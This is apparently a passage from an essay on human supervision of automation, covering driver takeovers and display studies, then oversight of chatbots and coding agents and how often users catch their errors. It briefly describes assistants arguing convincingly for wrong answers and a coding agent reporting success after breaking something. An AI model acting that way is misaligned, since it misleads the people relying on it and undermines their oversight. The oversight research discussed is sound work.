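Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and steered along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They had no pedals, and their speed was fixed at 50 km/h. After one manual trial, each person drove eight automated trials, four with each kind of control. In every automated trial, the automation steered towards one of two motorcyclists and would have hit that rider unless the driver intervened. The researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

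Drivers reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations (p < .001). They also kept a longer minimum time to collision, but only by 0.35 standard deviations (p = .03). Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. They timed when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's under haptic shared control, but when the driver gained control of the wheel under traded control.

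This design can show which kind of steering makes it easier to correct an error that drivers are expecting. Both kinds of control had the same warning and the same number of failures, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. It says little about surprise. A common rule for estimating a probability from a few trials is

chance of failure = (failures so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

By the last automated trial, a driver has seen seven failures in seven trials, which puts the chance of another failure at 8 in 9. That failure then carries 0.17 bits of surprise, compared with about 10 bits for someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. Drivers still didn't know which motorcyclist the car would steer towards, but if they had worked out that it was always one of the two, this uncertainty added only one more bit.

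As in the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers soon knew to expect an error. Analysing only the first automated trial would reduce this problem, although the drivers would already have heard the warning. The experiment also cannot show whether the warning worked, because everyone received it. Participants reported feeling highly responsible with both kinds of control, which suggests that they had understood their role.

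### Making a mistake visible before the car moves

Instructions and practice change what a driver expects before a drive, and a display can correct her expectation during it. If the display shows the car's plan, she can see that the car has not accounted for an obstacle before it fails to slow down or turn.

On the test track, a display of the car's planned path for the next three seconds would have shown it running straight through the bag as soon as the bag came into full view. In the earlier calculation, waiting for the car to brake delayed the driver's response by 1.2 seconds. If she had read and believed the display at once, she could have responded up to 1.2 seconds sooner.

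A display reveals more about some failures than others. The table compares two displays, one that draws boxes around the objects the car has detected and one that draws a line showing its planned path.

| What goes wrong | Boxes | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not detect the hazard | Box missing | Runs through the hazard |
| The car detects the hazard but plans badly | Box present | Runs through the hazard |
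| The car plans well but does not carry out the plan | Box present | Avoids the hazard |

In the last row, both displays look normal while the car heads for a crash. A driver who trusts either display would have more reason to wait than a driver without one.

A planned path is also hard to interpret behind a moving vehicle. If Anna follows the van 2.5 seconds behind, a line showing her car's planned path for the next three to five seconds always passes through the van's current position, even when the ACC is working correctly. She would also need to see planned braking.

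### Continuous feedback and projected paths

An ACC display can show how close the system is to its limits. Anna could then learn how hard her ACC can brake even if she has only seen it handle gentle slowing. Seppelt's (2009) dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, developed this idea and concluded that such feedback could help people match their trust to what the automation can do.

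Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested continuous feedback with 48 drivers in a simulator. Their first experiment compared adaptive cruise control (ACC) that gave separate warnings with ACC that continuously showed its state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the ACC more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted proactively when it failed. The second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display worked best. Seppelt and Lee conclude that cars should tell drivers what the automation is doing, not just alert them when it fails. The results fit the expectancy account well. They are evidence of earlier action and better understanding, which should help prevent crashes, but they are not direct evidence of fewer crashes.

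Other researchers have shown drivers the car's planned path. *Walking the Line*, a conference abstract from Kyung Hun Jung's laboratory, outlines a simulator experiment in which people monitored an automated car with or without its planned route projected in front of them. The car could crash without issuing a takeover request. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied the same idea in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*. According to a later literature review, the projected path improved drivers' takeover responses to silent failures.

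Showing a car's planned path can also help people who are not driving. In *Is my AV crashing?* (2023), 394 drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with a display that predicted either a safe or an unsafe manoeuvre, and decided whether the driver should intervene. With the path, people anticipated failures with 87% accuracy, while boxes around objects had no significant effect. One likely reason is that people can see a path running through a pedestrian, but have to notice for themselves that a box is missing. Still photographs test whether people can recognise a mistake, but not whether they would do so while driving or steer in time.

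In a simulator study, two versions of a trajectory pointer, a display that shows where the car is heading, reduced collisions by 56 to 90%, according to a summary by the US Department of Transportation (2024). Drivers with one version took hold of the wheel with 4.02 seconds left before a collision, and those with the other had 2.20 seconds left. The first group therefore had 82.7% more time left, although the summary describes this as an 82.7% faster reaction. If both groups started braking for a stationary object at those moments, the first would need to brake only about 55% as hard.

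### Six silent failures with four displays

The most detailed comparison of what to show is by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*. They tested 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car. The drivers all had, or were familiar with, this kind of automation. A head-up display, which makes images appear on the road ahead, showed one of four things:

- nothing (the comparison group)
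- coloured boxes and labels for the objects the car had detected
- the planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area showing how much room the car had to stop
- both the boxes and the path

Each driver used one display, either in daylight or at night, and met six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. In three, the hazard, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light, was in plain view. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. Depending on the display, either the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through the hazard.

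After each event, drivers whose displays showed boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than the comparison group did. The average rating was 5.2 and the highest was 7. Drivers shown both boxes and the planned path rated their awareness lower than those shown boxes alone, perhaps because there was too much to take in. Trust ratings, which ranged from 0 to 91, rose by 15.5 points with the path alone and by 20.8 points with both the path and boxes.

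Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary, and the type of display had no significant effect on whether they did. Lighting and visibility mattered far more. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden.

Wang and colleagues still conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. They split each display's effect on success into a part that runs through awareness and a remainder. In the model's units, the two parts are 0.43 and 0.01 for the boxes, and 0.33 and −0.34 for the planned path, which nearly cancel out. Neither remainder is statistically significant, so the path may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped overall.

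Another problem with the indirect effect is that the awareness ratings, like the trust ratings on the test track, came after each event. Success could therefore have raised the ratings rather than resulted from awareness.

The experiment was also small. The researchers calculated that 12 drivers per display gave them only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the study may have missed a useful benefit from the displays. Every driver had also practised with one silent failure beforehand, which may have made the comparison group unusually wary and left less for a display to improve.

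The researchers recorded electrical activity from the brain and from muscles in the forearm and calf. Higher awareness ratings were associated with weaker alpha waves over the parietal region at the back of the head (p = .008), a pattern that often accompanies visual attention. But awareness did not significantly predict when the muscles became active, and models in which displays changed brain or muscle activity by raising awareness fitted the data poorly. The recordings therefore suggest that the ratings reflect something about attention, but they don't show that a display produced a prediction error or that such an error made anyone act.

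This experiment also counted a response as a success if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way before the collision, whether or not that would have prevented a crash. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before impact. At an assumed speed of 50 km/h, a driver who brakes that late for a stationary object has to slow down at 6.3 m/s², which is hard but possible. Braking half a second before impact would also count as a success, but the driver would need to slow down at 13.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

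### What displays can cost

A display that directs attention also uses some of it. Seppelt and Lee found that the visual and mental demands of continuous feedback depend on its complexity and which sense it uses. A head-up display avoids some of these demands by putting information where the driver should already be looking. *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, a study of malfunctions in partially automated cars, tested one for this reason. A head-up display can still clutter the view, as the lower awareness with the combined display suggests.

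Displays can also use touch. Some drivers in the steering experiment said that subtle forces in the wheel helped them understand what the car was going to do, and they could feel these without looking away from the road. Strong forces had the opposite effect and felt intrusive.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem on real roads than in experiments. Wang and colleagues prepared their images in advance, so a missing box was a reliable sign of trouble. If a real display fails to mark 1 in 100 harmless objects and Anna passes 500 of them per trip, she will see an average of five missing boxes each trip. If the car misses a dangerous object once in 1,000 trips, there will be about 5,000 harmless missing boxes for each dangerous one, and she will soon learn to ignore them.

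Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, even though they rated it just after it had failed. This added trust is not clearly a benefit. If trust makes people look less often or wait longer, a display that makes mistakes easier to see could also make drivers less likely to look for them. The path's two cancelling effects would fit this, but the estimates are far too uncertain to be evidence for it.

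Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tried the opposite approach, giving drivers less reason to expect help. In some conditions, people drove the car themselves and the automation intervened only when an eye tracker classified them as distracted. Some of these drivers saw a message when this happened. Others saw nothing and believed they were driving an ordinary car so, in terms of the theory, they could not wait for the automation to act.

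The 91 participants, all students, also did a visual memory task. Each drive lasted under three minutes and included a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. Those who supervised automation looked away more and failed to respond to hazards more often than those with the backup system or no automation. Hiding the backup system's status caused no appreciable harm. But a real owner would learn about the system from the manual, the salesperson or its first intervention, and might then start to rely on it.

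## Supervising AI assistants

Someone who uses a chatbot or a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) is in a similar position to a driver with ACC. The assistant usually does the work well, and the user is supposed to catch its mistakes. Suppose Anna also uses a coding agent at work and asks it to fix a bug. If the agent reports success but has broken something else, that is a silent failure, and so is a confident wrong answer from a chatbot. If the agent stops to ask for help or states that it is unsure, Anna gets an alerted handover.

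As in driving, an alert does not make her ready to take over. If she has been doing something else, she first has to work out what the agent has done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but in early January 2026 about one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes.

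Expectancy should also apply to AI assistants, because Anna has good reason to expect an agent's next fix to work if its last hundred did. But the experiments with assistants described below measure trust and mistakes, and none of them tests predictive processing, so applying the theory to assistants is an inference from research on driving.

### Errors that do not loom

When ACC fails, looming grows until the driver has to act, whether or not she has noticed the failure. A wrong figure in a report looks the same after an hour as it did after a second. In an accumulation model, if the prediction error stays at zero, the evidence never reaches the threshold, however long Anna waits. To get more evidence, she has to take an epistemic action, such as opening the source or running a test. Unlike a driver, she can usually take as long as she likes.

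Some errors produce a stronger signal later, such as a program crash or a customer complaint. By then the damage may be done, and it may not be clear that the assistant caused it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback on an assistant's advice is often delayed, hard to interpret or missing.

A user who cannot predict the correct answer has a further problem. Suppose Anna asks for a number that could take any of 64 values. If she has no idea what it is, she gives each value a probability of 1/64, and every answer carries 6 bits of surprise, whether it is right or wrong. Now suppose she makes a rough estimate first and puts 7/8 of the probability on the eight values closest to it. An answer among those eight carries 3.2 bits and any other answer carries 8.8 bits, so a wrong answer far from her estimate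 stands out. (If her estimate is bad, a correct answer will stand out instead.)

A supervisor who has no estimate of the answer can still predict how a good one should read, but a wrong answer may match that prediction. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review written by a model, which was also asked to choose the most relevant papers. The review seemed competent at first, but spotting its faults took knowledge of the field, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

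Supervisors may not be able to rely on their own confidence to tell when an assistant is wrong, either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the system than without it, but their confidence did not track whether its suggestion was correct.

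### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

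Trained doctors who received AI advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was free of errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training did not fully protect doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped.

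In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer each question themselves before seeing an assistant's answer and the sources it cited. The doctors could then change their answers. The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it was wrong in an eighth of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the doctor's first answer had been right, and the doctor kept it in 31 (64.6%).

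Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. In predictive processing terms, the assistant's answer contradicted the doctors' prediction, and a citation that seemed to support that answer gave them a reason to revise the prediction. However, the numbers are small, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that the sources supported it.

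Greater expertise should give people a more precise prediction of the correct answer. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, supports this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time. The most experienced were correct 45.5% of the time, still 37 points below their accuracy with correct suggestions.

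The AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and adopting its errors made the pathologists' diagnoses worse in only 12. If people catch fewer errors when errors are rare, as the expectancy account predicts, the pathologists should have done badly. This does not refute the account, because the studies differ in the people, the tasks and how convincing the errors were. But the studies also don't show that rarer AI errors are harder to catch. Testing that would require an experiment in which similar people do the same task with assistants that make the same kinds of mistake at different rates.

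### What people learn from an assistant's record

Jones and colleagues tested directly how an assistant's earlier accuracy affects people. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. The assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant gave the wrong answer.

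The table shows how many of the students who had conversations with the assistant gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers after each question | Students did not see the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The assistant's record made a large difference to students who had seen the correct answers, but no statistically significant difference to those who had not. As with the gauges in the flight simulation, people could learn from failures only if they found out about them.

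A good record also made students more vulnerable to the next error, much as a driver whose ACC has always braked has more reason to wait. But any theory in which people learn from experience would predict this, so the result does not favour predictive processing in particular. Feedback showed students that they had been wrong about two of the four questions, although they had felt sure of their answers. This may have lowered their self-confidence, which could explain part of the gap between 67% and 38%. It cannot easily explain the gap between 67% and 21%, because both groups had learned the same thing about themselves.

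Trust in an assistant can form faster than Anna's trust in her ACC did. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues ended with a question that the students had been unsure about. The assistant changed about 90% of their answers, regardless of its record.

Knowing something about the subject gave students some protection against being misled. The surer they were of an answer, the harder it was to change. In the first conversation, which was always about an answer they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about. An expectancy account would predict this if people need an expectation of the correct answer to notice a wrong one, although the researchers had not planned the analysis.

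Many students still changed their answers despite strong expectations. Without feedback, 38% to 48% of those who talked to the assistant abandoned an answer they had been almost certain about, compared with 16% to 19% of those who saw only a hint. An assistant can argue convincingly for its own mistake, whereas ACC that fails to brake gives the driver no reason to dismiss the looming van.

### Approving and reviewing code

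At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The decline in step-by-step approval fits the idea that people check less as they come to trust a system, while their continued interruptions show that they do not simply stop supervising it. But neither measure shows how many errors users catch. People also interrupt for other reasons, such as the agent being slow, and those who let it act freely have more occasion to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions may also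 have been different from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

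The decline fits the evidence on rare targets, but fatigue could also explain it, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has been working for longer. The testers also had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most requests for approval with an automated check.

A request for approval looks like a takeover request, but it doesn't signal danger if the assistant is just as likely to make it before a safe command as before a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the request then leaves the odds of danger unchanged, so the user has to read the command itself to tell whether it is dangerous.

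In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because they know what they want the agent to do and can compare the plan with it, whereas they may have no expectation about what a particular command should look like. They may also reject plans as a matter of taste.

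Reviewing finished code raises similar problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review) at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

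The share of pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers don't reverse changes because of bugs they haven't noticed, and He and colleagues did not measure how many bugs reviewers missed.

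The extra workload is enough to explain why reviewers commented less, although they might have done so because they expected fewer mistakes. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same developer in the same month, which is hard to explain if reviewers had simply come to trust AI code more.

### When a better assistant makes fewer errors

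If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, they lose part of the benefit of a better assistant. In an invented example, Anna gives 500 tasks to an older assistant and 500 to a newer one, and checks every result.

| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 25 (5%) | 5 (1%) |
| Share of errors Anna catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 1.5 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 3.5 |

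The newer assistant makes 80% fewer errors, but Anna misses only 30% fewer. She is still better off. In general,

errors missed = tasks × error rate × share of errors missed

The share of errors that she misses has risen from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5, so the new assistant is an improvement only if the error rate falls by a larger factor. If it fell only to 2%, she would miss 7 errors instead of 5. She would also miss 7 if it fell to 1% but she gave the assistant 1,000 tasks because it worked so well.

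Anna would also overestimate how much the assistant had improved. She caught 20 errors before and catches 1.5 now, so it seems about 13 times as reliable when it is only 5 times as reliable. If she then checks less carefully, her detection rate will fall further. How far detection rates fall in practice is unknown, but the pathologists' results suggest that they need not fall as far as in this example.

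### Checking an assistant's work

The theory implies that Anna should form an expectation before she reads the output. For a calculation, she could estimate the answer roughly. Before the agent edits her code, she could write down which files it should need to change and what the program should do afterwards. This takes time, and it may be impossible when she has asked for help because she doesn't know the subject. It also doesn't fully protect her. The doctors in the dermatology study all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. Because none of them worked without answering first, we can't tell from the study how much it helped.

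An organisation could also plant known errors in the work that people review, then tell the reviewers which ones they missed. This would make errors less rare and provide the feedback that the students needed. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only to measure detection, so its study does not show whether planting errors improves detection.

Planted errors can help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose Anna catches 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30%, and finds 3 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 10, and she missed 7. But with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%, which would put the total between 6 and about 20. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate will be too low. Someone also has to remove all the planted errors before anyone uses the work.

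A second check helps most if it misses different errors from the first. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. If they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17. Their approval therefore added very little to the automated check, partly because the two tended to miss the same commands.

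Running the code or looking up the facts separately is a more independent check than asking the same assistant whether it is sure. Reading only the sources it cited is less independent, because the assistant chose them. The dermatology study suggests that such sources can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Ratings from other models can also warn users about doubtful answers when an assistant expresses no doubt itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light colour rating for each recommendation, averaged from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.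 The doctors saw both kinds of information together, so it is unclear which one helped. Errors would also be far rarer with a reliable assistant, and a much larger share of the warnings might then be false alarms.

An assistant that flags its own doubts could help in the same way. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Users may then assume that all is well when the assistant raises no doubts, as drivers may when a car announces most of its failures. It would be safer for the assistant to list what it has and hasn't checked, for example that it changed the code but did not run the tests.

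Anna should also check some results that carry no warning, although random checks are unlikely to find rare errors. Suppose the newer assistant makes 5 errors in 500 tasks and flags 3 of them. If she thoroughly checks 50 unflagged results at random, she has only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the other two errors. She would do better to spend most of that time on the results where a mistake would cause the most harm.
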